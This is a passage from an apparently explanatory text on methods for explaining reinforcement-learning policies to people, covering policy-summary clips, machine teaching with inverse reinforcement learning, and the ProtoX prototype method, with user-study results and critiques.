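| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent states | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Clips of good moments hid the far-sighted player's weakness, and clips of bad moments made the good player look worse than it was. The mixture of frequent and infrequent states worked best overall. Variety alone was not enough. The summary with one clip of each type did poorly and left people the least confident.

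The high numbers for the water-fearing player are partly due to how the study measured the truth. An agent that never enters the river never dies there, so a participant who correctly said it needed practice on the river would have counted as wrong.

Sequeira and Gervasio warn that users extrapolate beyond the clips, and suggest adding overall performance figures and a short note on what each clip is meant to show. (Another approach is to choose clips by modelling what a viewer will infer from them.)

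### Starting from unusual states

All of these methods select from what the policy happened to do. A car that drives well will rarely have two wheels on the grass, so there may be no such moment to select. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, create such moments by running the policy, pausing it at a random point, and letting a second policy steer the agent somewhere unusual. The original policy then takes over, and the user watches what it does. The agent gets there by taking ordinary actions, so the user sees only states that it can reach.

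The experiment used a grid of four connected rooms. In the first task, the agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from the room used in the test. Participants watched ten clips, then picked the agent's real behaviour from three possible continuations, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the second task, they predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point.

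| Clips shown | Picked the right continuation | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| From unusual states | 36% | 69% |

The new method was significantly better in the first task, but only because people who saw the other clips did far worse than guessing. One of the wrong continuations always reached the goal. People who had only seen the agent succeed probably chose that one, and Frost and colleagues noticed participants assuming that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. With ten people per group, the exact percentages are uncertain. The differences in the second task were not significant.

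The experiment also favoured the method, because the researchers could program the second policy to reach every part of the grid evenly. The approach would not help much if the environment changed. For example, a user who watched clips of the car recovering from dry grass would learn little about how it would move on an icy road.

### Where two policies disagree

Users often have to choose between policies, and separate summaries of each may not help. Two good driving agents will probably treat the same moments as important and act alike in them, even if they differ elsewhere. The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm of Amitai and Amir looks for the differences directly. One agent acts while the algorithm checks what the other would do in each state. When they disagree, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the algorithm records both paths. It then returns to the point of disagreement and continues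 with the first agent. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the acting agent determines which states come up.

Many disagreements are trivial, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right. The algorithm therefore ranks them by how different the outcomes are after $h$ steps:

$$\text{Im} = \left|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

Here $s^L_{+h}$ and $s^D_{+h}$ are the states that the two agents reach, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, after rescaling them to be comparable. If both cars end up safely past the slower vehicle, the difference is close to zero.

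In one study, 74 participants had to pick the better agent from pairs of reasonably good Frogger agents. Those who saw moments where the two agents disagreed did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The HIGHLIGHTS group apparently did worse partly because of a single clip in which the best agent hopped between logs and looked indecisive.

A second study asked 45 people which of two simulated drivers had a given trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. Clips of disagreements worked significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver all happened to show it in the bottom lane, although its training had rewarded distance and not lane choice. In both studies, people were about equally confident and satisfied with either method.

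### Before and after an update

The same idea can help people judge whether a change to a policy was an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected any moves they disliked. The system then offered a replacement policy, the one of six trained policies that best matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that the replacement could be worse than the original.

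The 280 people in the analysis went through five such rounds. One group received no demonstration and got every update automatically. The others decided whether to accept each update after seeing the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update made the policy worse on average over 18 boards, the group that saw the largest difference made correct decisions 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the corrected board. Seeing the corrected board was better for judging that board alone. When updates helped, 89.8% of that group's decisions about the board were correct, compared with 77.7% in the other group. People who saw the corrected board also felt more strongly that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent, but overall satisfaction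 did not differ significantly between groups. User ratings alone would therefore have made the corrected board look at least as good, even though it was worse at revealing harmful updates.

Choosing the board with the largest difference can still mislead. If an update loses one point on 17 of 18 boards and gains ten on the other, it is worse on average, but the user will see the gain. The method also requires a reliable way to score the policies. Solomon and colleagues had one because they defined the game's rewards themselves.

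### Adding saliency maps to clips

Clips show what a policy does but not which inputs it relies on, so combining them with saliency maps seems natural. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this combination in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had trained on the normal score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an added penalty for being caught. The 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of randomly sampled moments, with or without maps.

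The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. Adding maps made no significant difference, although there were signs that they helped people describe strategies in their own words when the clips were well chosen. Most participants did not mention the maps when explaining their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that moving maps are hard to follow and that people do not know how to interpret them. One participant could not say whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to focus on a small area. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead pairs clips with a breakdown of the expected reward.

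### What the clips leave out

The main limit on all these summaries is coverage. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the probability that it is absent from $n$ independently sampled episodes is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in one episode in 1,000, the probability that a sample of 300 episodes does not contain it is $0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$. With the 50 games that Amir and Amir used, the probability is 0.95. It would take about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording the behaviour at least once. A behaviour that never appears in 300 episodes could still plausibly occur in as many as one episode in 100, which may be far too often for a fault such as sudden hard braking.

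Users see a recorded behaviour only if the summary includes it. Fifty laps of the track at 732 frames each come to 36,600 frames, and five 40-frame clips show about 0.5% of them. More clips would help, but people can watch only a limited number, which is one reason *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses written summaries instead.

The calculation also assumes that the sampled episodes resemble those that will occur when the policy is in use. If the simulator never produces a motorcycle approaching from behind, the episodes won't show how the car reacts to one, however many are sampled.

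Viewers cannot tell from a clip how rare an event is, because a crash looks the same whether the car crashes on every lap or on one lap in 50. Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely each situation is, so that they do not give it too much or too little weight.

Methods based on Q-values also have the problem that the Q-values may be missing or wrong. A policy trained to copy a human driver, for example, may output only action probabilities. The entropy of those probabilities can be used instead, but entropy can be low even when little is at stake. If there is an estimate of how good each state is, one can simulate one step of each action and calculate approximate Q-values from the results.

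Wrong Q-values are harder to deal with because they can hide the policy's mistakes. Suppose the car has not learned that braking hard is dangerous when a motorcycle is close behind. Its Q-values for braking and coasting may then be almost equal, so the state gets a low importance score and the user never sees it. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance estimates of several agents, which would help only if at least one of them had learned that braking hard is dangerous there.

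## Choosing examples by modelling what the user will infer

Someone who watches a car brake for a hairpin will infer something about how it drives elsewhere. *Machine teaching* assumes a model of how people generalise from examples, then searches for the examples that would give such a learner an accurate understanding of the policy. HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods choose clips by properties of the policy, such as gaps between Q-values, without accounting for what viewers will infer.

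In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to a simulated self-driving car. They assume that people explain a car's behaviour by what it is trying to achieve. A passenger who knows that the car prioritises safety far above speed can expect it to brake and merge behind another car. Working out a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Engineers mostly use it to let machines learn from people, but here the user learns from examples chosen by an algorithm. An empty motorway would be a poor example because cautious and aggressive cars drive along it in the same way.

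### Ruling out reward weights

These methods treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. Suppose the track car's reward has two weights, $w_1$ for each second it takes and $w_2$ for each strip of gravel it crosses. The user knows that both are negative but not how large they are. The car can reach the finish in 60 seconds by crossing one strip of gravel, or in 85 seconds by a detour on tarmac. It takes the detour. If it is maximising its reward, then

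$$85w_1 \ge 60w_1 + w_2, \quad \text{so} \quad w_2 \le 25w_1$$

In other words, the weights penalize a strip of gravel at least as much as 25 seconds. An exact learner drops every pair of weights that violates this inequality. Doubling both weights would not change any of the car's choices, so demonstrations can reveal only their ratio. We can therefore set $w_1 = -1$.

Say the true $w_2$ is −30 and the learner starts with six possible values: −10, −20, −30, −40, −50 and −60. The algorithm can choose among four tracks with detours of different lengths.

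| Extra time on the detour | What the car does | Values of $w_2$ ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | takes the detour | none |
| 25 seconds | takes the detour | −10, −20 |
| 35 seconds | crosses the gravel | −40, −50, −60 |
| 55 seconds | crosses the gravel | −60 |

It shows the 35-second detour first, because that rules out the largest number of wrong values, and then the 25-second one, which leaves only −30. The learner can now predict what the car will do in cases unlike either demonstration. For example, if two strips of gravel lie across the short route and the detour adds 45 seconds, the car will take the detour, because it would lose 60 points by crossing the gravel.

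In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that determines the reward in this way. Their algorithm, SCOT, lists the inequalities that the whole policy implies, discards the redundant ones, and repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities.

SCOT's demonstrations did not teach people especially well. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed 54 people two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games, such as delivering a package while avoiding mud, then asked them to find the agent's best route on new maps. Participants got 61% right after SCOT's demonstrations, compared with 65% and 67% after demonstrations that in theory carried less information. The differences were not significant, but people found SCOT's demonstrations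 the least informative.

The theory was better at predicting which new cases people would get wrong. On some maps the same route is best under a wide range of reward weights, so a rough idea of the reward is enough, while on others only a narrow range leads to the right route. Across all 162 participants in the 2021 work, success fell from 89% on the wide-range maps to 36% on the narrow-range ones.

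### Learners who overlook small differences

Huang and colleagues' algorithm needed only one demonstration, chosen from 21,216 highway situations, to teach an exact learner the correct weights. In that situation, every wrong set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. But a person may not notice a slight difference, or be able to tell which path is best under a given reward.

Huang and colleagues therefore describe the learner's belief with probabilities. After watching trajectories $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n$, the learner's belief in weights $w$ is

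$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid w)$$

For an exact learner, $P(\xi_i \mid w)$ is 1 if the trajectory is the best one under $w$ and 0 otherwise. A more forgiving learner keeps $w$ if the best trajectory under $w$ is within some distance of the one shown, or gradually lowers the probability of $w$ as that distance grows. Huang and colleagues measured distance in three ways: by the difference in reward, by how far apart the two paths were on the road, and by whether both used the same manoeuvre, such as merging in front of another car.

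They recruited 191 people and analysed the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples chosen for one kind of learner, then picked the car's path from four options in six new situations and rated their confidence. Examples worked best when they were chosen for a learner who eliminates weights but tolerates small differences in the path. People who saw these examples did significantly better than people who saw the single example for an exact learner, but not significantly better than another group who watched the car in eight random situations.

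The answers suggested why. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. On tests where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then added examples until every type of manoeuvre appeared. With this change their method did beat random examples, although only narrowly (p = 0.049) and without a correction for the number of comparisons. Random examples that covered every manoeuvre were not significantly better than ordinary random ones, so the model of the learner seems to have contributed something. (*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) proposes a fully Bayesian version of this kind of selection.)

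### Learners who copy similar cases

A user may recall the most similar situation they have seen and expect the same action, without thinking about rewards. Methods that compare new states with recorded ones, called prototypes, encourage the same reasoning. On the track with two strips of gravel and a 45-second detour, a user who reasons this way would go by the nearest example, the one with the 35-second detour, and wrongly predict that the car will cross the gravel. This user needs to see a track with two strips, which would be redundant for someone who had worked out the reward.

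Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared the two kinds of learner. They state the general problem as

$$\max_{T}\; \rho\big(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = k$$

where $T$ is a set of $k$ examples, $M$ is the assumed learner, $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that this learner would reconstruct from the examples, and $\rho$ measures its similarity to the real policy $\pi$. For a learner who infers rewards, they used SCOT. For a learner who copies, they repeatedly added the state that would leave the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

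On three tasks, simulated learners generally reconstructed the policy best from examples chosen for their type of learner. Lage and colleagues then gave 147 people one of two tasks. In one, the policy chose drugs in a simulation of HIV treatment, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. In the other, an agent moved over a grid of coloured tiles, some of which carried rewards or penalties. Participants saw examples chosen for one type of learner and predicted the action in nine new states.

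| Task (score from guessing) | Examples chosen for a learner who | Simulated learner of that kind | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment (25%) | copies | 67% | 45% |
| HIV treatment (25%) | infers rewards | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured tiles (20%) | copies | 78% | 38% |
| Coloured tiles (20%) | infers rewards | 100% | 37% |

In the treatment task, 78% of participants described comparing new cases with similar ones, and only one described reasoning about what the drugs were meant to achieve. The examples chosen for a copying learner worked significantly better than the others, perhaps partly because they were shown as separate cases while the others came in short sequences.

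In the tile task, 15% of participants described copying, 27% described inferring rewards, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no significant difference. People who described inferring rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described copying. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said only tile colour mattered. An assumed learner can therefore reason as a real user does but attend to different features.

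### Lessons, tests and corrections

The most helpful example also depends on what the user already believes. After seeing the car take a 25-second detour, a user might think that it avoids gravel at any cost. Watching it cross the gravel when the detour takes 35 seconds would correct that belief. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) samples weights that fit what the user has seen, works out what each would lead the user to expect, and shows the demonstration that most narrows the remaining range.

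They compared this method with their earlier one in a study of 216 people. Success on hard tests rose from 37% to 44%, but success on easy tests fell from 90% to 83%, and the overall difference was not significant. The new demonstrations also took more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few may have differed too much from what people expected. Teaching about features one at a time had no significant effect, perhaps because each game had only three.

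Their next method checks what the user has learned. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, divide the material into short lessons, each about one trade-off, such as how long a detour the robot will take to avoid mud. After each lesson, the user has to predict the robot's route on a map that looks different from the demonstrations. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct route and a simpler demonstration of the missed point, then tests the user again. If the user fails again, it gives more tests and corrections until the user gets one right. The program keeps a large set of beliefs the user might hold about the weights and adjusts their probabilities after every demonstration and answer.

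The analysis compared three groups of 68 people, with the same median number of demonstrations and tests across groups. It measured *regret*, which is how much less reward a participant's predicted route would earn than the best route.

| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| The same, plus further demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

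The full procedure cut regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, mostly because of the harder of the two games. The middle group did not differ significantly from either other group. People rated their own understanding about the same under all three methods, so their ratings would not have revealed the improvement.

### Teaching with wrong answers

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to find the mistake, which can help them remember the material later. Narayan (2025) tried this with robot policies in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. Participants learned two games. In one, a taxi delivers a package, with penalties for mud and rewards for recharging. In the other, a robot can pick up a skateboard that reduces the penalty for each later step.

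Everyone saw the same demonstrations and the same test maps during the lessons, but did different things with the maps:

- The control group predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group predicted the route and wrote down their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave and explained the correct one.

Narayan took the wrong routes from mistakes that were common in the data from Lee and colleagues' 2024 study, so the routes reflected real misunderstandings. All participants got feedback on their own mistakes.

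The study began with 39 people in groups of 14, 13 and 12. They took a test straight after the lessons, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes or regret on either test, in how their scores changed between tests, in their ratings of how much each exercise had helped, or in how taxing they found the learning.

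On average, the control group gave fewer correct routes on the second test than on the first, while the other two groups gave more. Narayan takes this as a sign that self-explanation and erroneous examples improve retention. The evidence is weak, because the differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret) and only 8 to 12 people per group came back. The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a better test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

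The 363 written explanations came from 25 people. Fifteen reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, two mostly copied earlier examples, and the rest mainly restated the task or said how confident they were. Those who reasoned about rewards generally did better on the tests. But nobody assigned them to reason that way, so people who are good at such puzzles may simply be more likely to think about rewards.

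### Users who differ from the assumed learner

The examples these methods choose work better the more closely the assumed learner matches the user, and no single learner matches everyone. Most people copied in the HIV task, while most of Narayan's participants thought about rewards. In Lee and colleagues' 2021 study, some people seemed to switch between the two. That study's tutorial named the features that carried rewards, which may have encouraged people to think about rewards.

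One response is to question each user first. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, start with a list of policies that the user might think the robot follows. The user predicts what the robot would do in selected states, and the program uses the answers to estimate how strongly the user believes in each policy. It then picks examples to move that user towards the robot's actual policy, allowing for the chance that the user may misunderstand an example.

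Estimating beliefs from a few answers proved difficult. Qian and colleagues told 33 people what a robot was trying to do and asked each of them 12 questions about its actions. The program then used their answers to estimate which policy each person had been told about. It succeeded for 12 people in a rescue task with 24 candidate policies, but for only two in a navigation task with 32. It often chose a policy almost identical to the right one. Participants also had trouble working out the robot's actions from the description. On average, they answered 9 of the 12 rescue questions and 6 of the 12 navigation questions correctly.

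In a second experiment, 30 people learned a robot's policy and then had to learn how it had changed after a software update. The 15 who received personalised examples scored higher than the 15 who received standard ones, both when predicting actions and when ranking the robot's goals.

Methods based on IRL also assume that everything the policy does serves its reward, which is a problem when the policy makes mistakes. If a car brakes hard because its software has misjudged a motorcycle's path, a user who looks for a purpose may conclude that the car's reward gives great weight to keeping its distance, and expect it to be cautious everywhere. Qian and colleagues avoid this assumption because their candidate policies do not have to be optimal for any reward, but the candidates must then include the car's real policy, with its mistakes.

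## Learning prototypes from recorded behaviour: ProtoX

Prototypes suit users who predict what a policy will do by recalling a similar case. A *prototype* is a real recorded state that stands for a scenario. A user who wonders why a car braked can look at the prototypes that resemble the state in which it braked. In *ProtoX*, Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) adapted a method for recognising birds in photographs to learn prototypes from recordings of an agent.

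### Recognising a bird by its resemblance to stored examples

Someone who identifies a woodpecker may point out that its head and wings look like those of other woodpeckers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built this kind of comparison into a neural network called ProtoPNet. The network divides a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. It then compares the patches with stored prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype is itself a patch of a training photograph, such as a woodpecker's head. If $d$ is the distance between the numbers for a patch and those for a prototype, their similarity is

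$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when $d = 0$. For each prototype, the network keeps the score of the best-matching patch, and each species gets a weighted sum of these scores. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird scored 6.5 against a head prototype and 4.4 against a wing prototype for that species, and the network classified it correctly.

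Training pulls each photograph towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from the prototypes of other species. Similarity to a prototype initially has a weight of +1 for the prototype's species and −0.5 for every other species. Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of the same species, so that each prototype can be shown as a picture. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes.

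ProtoPNet's explanation describes how the network reaches its answer, because the comparisons are part of the calculation. Chen and colleagues contrast this with searching a trained network for examples that activate it strongly. These examples play no part in the calculation, so an explanation based on them may be unfaithful.

### Why a policy needs a different kind of similarity

Two states in which a policy takes the same action may not look alike, whereas two photographs of the same species usually share visible features. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, green pipes and holes in the ground look different but belong together because both are obstacles the player jumps over.

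The opposite problem occurs when an agent changes its action. Mario may be running in one frame and start to jump in the next, although the picture has hardly changed. Ragodos and colleagues call a state a *flip point* if the agent's action there differs from its action one step earlier. On the race track, the first frame in which the car brakes is a flip point, and it looks almost the same as the frame before, when the car was accelerating.

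ProtoX therefore has to combine *visual similarity*, which makes a match easy for a user to accept, with *scenario similarity*, which connects states in which the agent acts alike for similar reasons.

### Learning which states belong together

ProtoX learns from recordings of an agent playing a game. The recordings pair each state (a short stack of recent frames) with the action the agent took. Ragodos and colleagues used 30,000 such pairs per agent to train ProtoX to predict the action from the state, which is known as *behavioural cloning*. This training requires no access to the agent's network or to the game, so somebody with only a car's camera recordings and control logs could in principle use ProtoX.

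The first part of ProtoX is an *encoder*, a network that turns each state into a list of numbers. Nobody has labelled which frames look alike, so the encoder learns from timing and actions instead. Each training example is a group of four states, or *quadruplet*. For a frame $s$ in which the track car is braking, the other three might be:

- $s^+$, a frame from a moment later, with the car still braking
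- $s^-$, a frame from just before, with the car still accelerating
- $s^{--}$, a frame from the other side of the track

Writing $D(x,y)$ for the squared distance between the encodings of two states, the loss for the quadruplet is

$$\max\big(D(s,s^+) - D(s,s^-) + m_1,\, 0\big) + \max\big(D(s,s^+) - D(s^-,s^{--}) + m_2,\, 0\big)$$

The first term is zero when the accelerating frame's squared distance from $s$ exceeds the other braking frame's by at least $m_1$. If those squared distances are 3 and 4, respectively, and $m_1 = 1$, the term is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. The second term makes the distance between the two unlike frames, $s^-$ and $s^{--}$, exceed the distance between the two braking frames. The encoder also learns to reconstruct the original picture from the numbers it produces. Ragodos and colleagues then freeze the encoder.

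ProtoX calls what the encoder learns visual similarity, but acknowledges that it also reflects time and action. The training pushes $s$ and $s^-$ apart, although they would look nearly identical to a person.

This stage does not bring pipes and holes together. For that, ProtoX has a second part that multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix $A$, which it learns while predicting actions. A free choice of $A$ could undo what the encoder has learned, so the training penalises

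$$\text{Iso} = \lVert A^\top A - I \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the penalty were zero, $A$ would be an *isometry*, which leaves every distance unchanged. The layer can therefore bring two scenarios together only by departing somewhat from an isometry, and the weight on the penalty controls how far it may go.

To see the effect of the extra layer, Ragodos and colleagues found the 30 states closest to a frame of Mario jumping over a hole, both before and after the layer. The states found before it also showed Mario jumping over a hole, while those found after it included states with a green pipe.

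### From similarities to an action

ProtoX learns a fixed number of prototypes for each action. It converts the distance $d$ between a new state and a prototype into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sim} = e^{-0.05\,d}$$

It then computes the *evidence* for each action $a$ by multiplying the similarity to every prototype $j$ by a learned weight and adding up the results:

$$e^a = \sum_j w^a_j \,\text{sim}_j$$

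ProtoX predicts the action with the most evidence. In an invented example, Mario approaches an obstacle, and ProtoX has two prototypes for jumping and one for running.

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for JUMP | Adds to JUMP | Weight for RUN | Adds to RUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUMP, at a pipe | 10 | 0.61 | 10 | 6.07 | −5 | −3.03 |
| JUMP, at a hole | 20 | 0.37 | 10 | 3.68 | −5 | −1.84 |
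| RUN, on clear ground | 40 | 0.14 | −5 | −0.68 | 10 | 1.35 |
| Total evidence | | | | 9.1 | | −3.5 |

ProtoX predicts a jump, and the explanation is that this state resembles the one at the pipe and, to a lesser extent, the one at the hole.

The most similar prototype does not always determine the action. If the running prototype were 5 away instead of 40, its similarity would be 0.78, the highest of the three. Jumping would still outscore running by 5.9 to 2.9 because two jumping prototypes contribute to its score. A user who relied on the most similar picture would predict the wrong action. ProtoX's explanation of a decision includes the weights, but someone predicting an action without running the program would probably rely on the pictures.

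### Training on real states and removing duplicates

Ragodos and colleagues train the matrix, the prototypes and the weights together, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE} + \lambda_1\,\text{Sep} + \lambda_2\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_3\,\text{Rep} + \lambda_4\,\text{Iso}$$

where the $\lambda$s set the importance of each term. CE (cross-entropy) penalises ProtoX for predicting actions that the agent did not take, and Iso is the penalty on the matrix. The other three shape the prototypes:

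- Clst (clustering) is the average distance from a state to the nearest prototype for the same action, so every state should have a suitable prototype nearby.
- Sep (separation) is minus the average distance from a state to the nearest prototype for a different action, so minimising it pushes the two apart.
- Rep (representability) adds up the squared distance from each prototype to its nearest recorded state, so no prototype should end up far from anything the agent encountered.

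During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any possible picture. After every 25 passes through the data, ProtoX therefore moves each prototype to the closest encoding of a recorded state. This step, called *projection*, ensures that users see something that really happened. It works best when the move is short, and the Rep term is meant to keep it short.

Several prototypes often end up as the same state. ProtoX then merges them into one and adjusts the weights to account for the duplicates. For instance, two identical prototypes that each have a weight of 5 for jumping can become one with a weight of 10, without changing any prediction. On the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

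Seventeen pictures are few enough to look through, but such a small set may leave out rare scenarios. If a motorcycle closes in from behind in 30 of 30,000 recorded states, ProtoX could have no prototype for those states, predict the policy's action wrongly in all of them, and lose only 0.1 percentage points of fidelity.

### How often ProtoX matched the agent

Ragodos and colleagues tested ProtoX on agents for Pong, the submarine game Seaquest and two levels of *Super Mario Bros.* They measured fidelity on 10,000 new states from each agent's own play. They also trained an ordinary image-recognition network on the same recordings to find out how much using prototypes reduced accuracy.

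| Game | Prototypes after merging | Fidelity: ProtoX | Fidelity: ordinary network | Correct at flip points: ProtoX | Correct at flip points: ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

The prototypes lower fidelity by three percentage points on average. Flip points, where the agent changes its action, are a harder test. If an agent changes its action once every 20 frames, a rule that repeats the previous action will be right 95% of the time but wrong at every flip point. ProtoX predicted 84% to 94% of flip points correctly, which shows that it can detect differences between frames that look nearly the same. The loss from using prototypes is more noticeable here. On level 8-3, ProtoX missed 11% of the changes and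 the ordinary network missed 1%.

These results come from a single training run per game, so we don't know how much the figures would vary between runs. The test states also came from the same agents playing the same games. A Mario level has a fixed layout, so an agent that plays it well will probably pass through much the same places each time. We can't tell from high fidelity on such states whether ProtoX would predict the agent's action after an unusual mistake.

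### The comparison with decision trees

Ragodos and colleagues also compared ProtoX with VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a policy. VIPER's trees matched the agent's action in only 45% of Pong states and 31% of Seaquest states. At flip points, the match rates were 44% and 24%.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced VIPER, reports a tree with 769 nodes that played Pong perfectly, averaging 21 out of 21 over 50 games. That tree imitated a different agent, but the contrast is probably mainly because the two papers measure different things. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward, and Bastani and colleagues judge the trees by the reward they earn. When the ball is moving away in Pong, the paddle's exact movement may hardly matter, so a tree can differ from the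 agent in those states and still win.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme example of this, a task in which the best policy earns $T$ points. One imitator differs from that policy at only one of the $T$ steps but earns nothing, while another differs at all but one and earns within a point of the maximum.

The inputs differed too. ProtoX worked from the frames, but VIPER cannot take images as input, so Ragodos and colleagues had to extract features such as the ball's position, and the tree could not use any information they left out. They also limited the trees to a depth of ten, although they found that deeper ones gained less than three percentage points. VIPER has an advantage in that it can run its trees in the game and collect the states they reach, while ProtoX has only the recordings.

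Agreement is still the right measure if the aim is to predict a particular agent, because a tree that plays perfectly but makes different moves does not help a user predict what that agent will do. But ProtoX's lead of 50 percentage points on Pong does not show that prototypes in general imitate agents better than trees do. A fairer test would give both methods the same features and train both to match the agent's actions.

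### Interpreting a prototype

A prototype is a picture without a caption, so users have to work out what it represents. To help them, Ragodos and colleagues overlaid the 60 states most similar to each prototype, which makes the features those states share easier to see.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. One prototype for the action FIRE shows an enemy approaching from the right. The submarine's position varies across the 60 similar states, but there are enemies to its right in all of them, so the prototype does seem to represent firing at enemies on the right.

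The evidence for another prototype, for the UP action, is less convincing. Ragodos and colleagues take it to mean that the submarine has rescued divers, has no enemies in front of it and can safely go up for oxygen. But the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers vary across the 60 similar states, which clearly share only the submarine's position. A user who accepted the original interpretation might expect the submarine to surface when its oxygen is low, although the similar states give little support for that.

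Some prototypes make no sense on their own. The Seaquest agent learned to fire at enemies before they appear on the screen, so several prototypes show it shooting at nothing. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoX does not explain this anticipation to users, and that people need a basic understanding of the game to interpret these prototypes. A clip that continued for a few seconds after the shot would show the enemy arriving.

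Some later work looks for patterns in stretches of play instead of single states. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, convert short sequences of states and actions into codes, then group codes that are similar or often follow one another. In Seaquest, the groups included moving down, moving left and refilling oxygen. Sequences can capture an action that takes time, but these labels mostly describe what the submarine is doing, and a user could not learn from them why it moved down.

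### Diagnosing an agent that never jumps

Ragodos and colleagues also used ProtoX to investigate a fault. They trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always dies when it runs into the first Goomba, a small walking enemy. They then trained ProtoX on recordings of this agent and gave it the state just before the collision. The closest prototype came from the start of the level, where the path is clear and running is safe.

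To find out why the two states matched, they covered parts of the prototype and measured how much the similarity changed. Only the sky seemed to matter. They concluded that the agent fails because it looks only at the sky. A second ProtoX, trained on a good agent, matched the same collision state to one in which Mario jumps and hits a brick to kill a Goomba. For that match, the area around Mario mattered.

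The conclusion about the bad agent does not follow from this striking contrast. An agent that never jumps provides no examples of jumping, so training does little to teach ProtoX to distinguish a Goomba from open ground. The sky could matter to ProtoX because of how its encoder works, regardless of what the agent responds to. Covering the Goomba in the agent's input, as in the saliency methods, would test the claim more directly. Ragodos and colleagues also knew about the fault in advance, and anyone who watched the agent play would have seen it at once. The example therefore does not show that ProtoX can reveal a fault that users would otherwise miss.

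### Matching actions for different reasons

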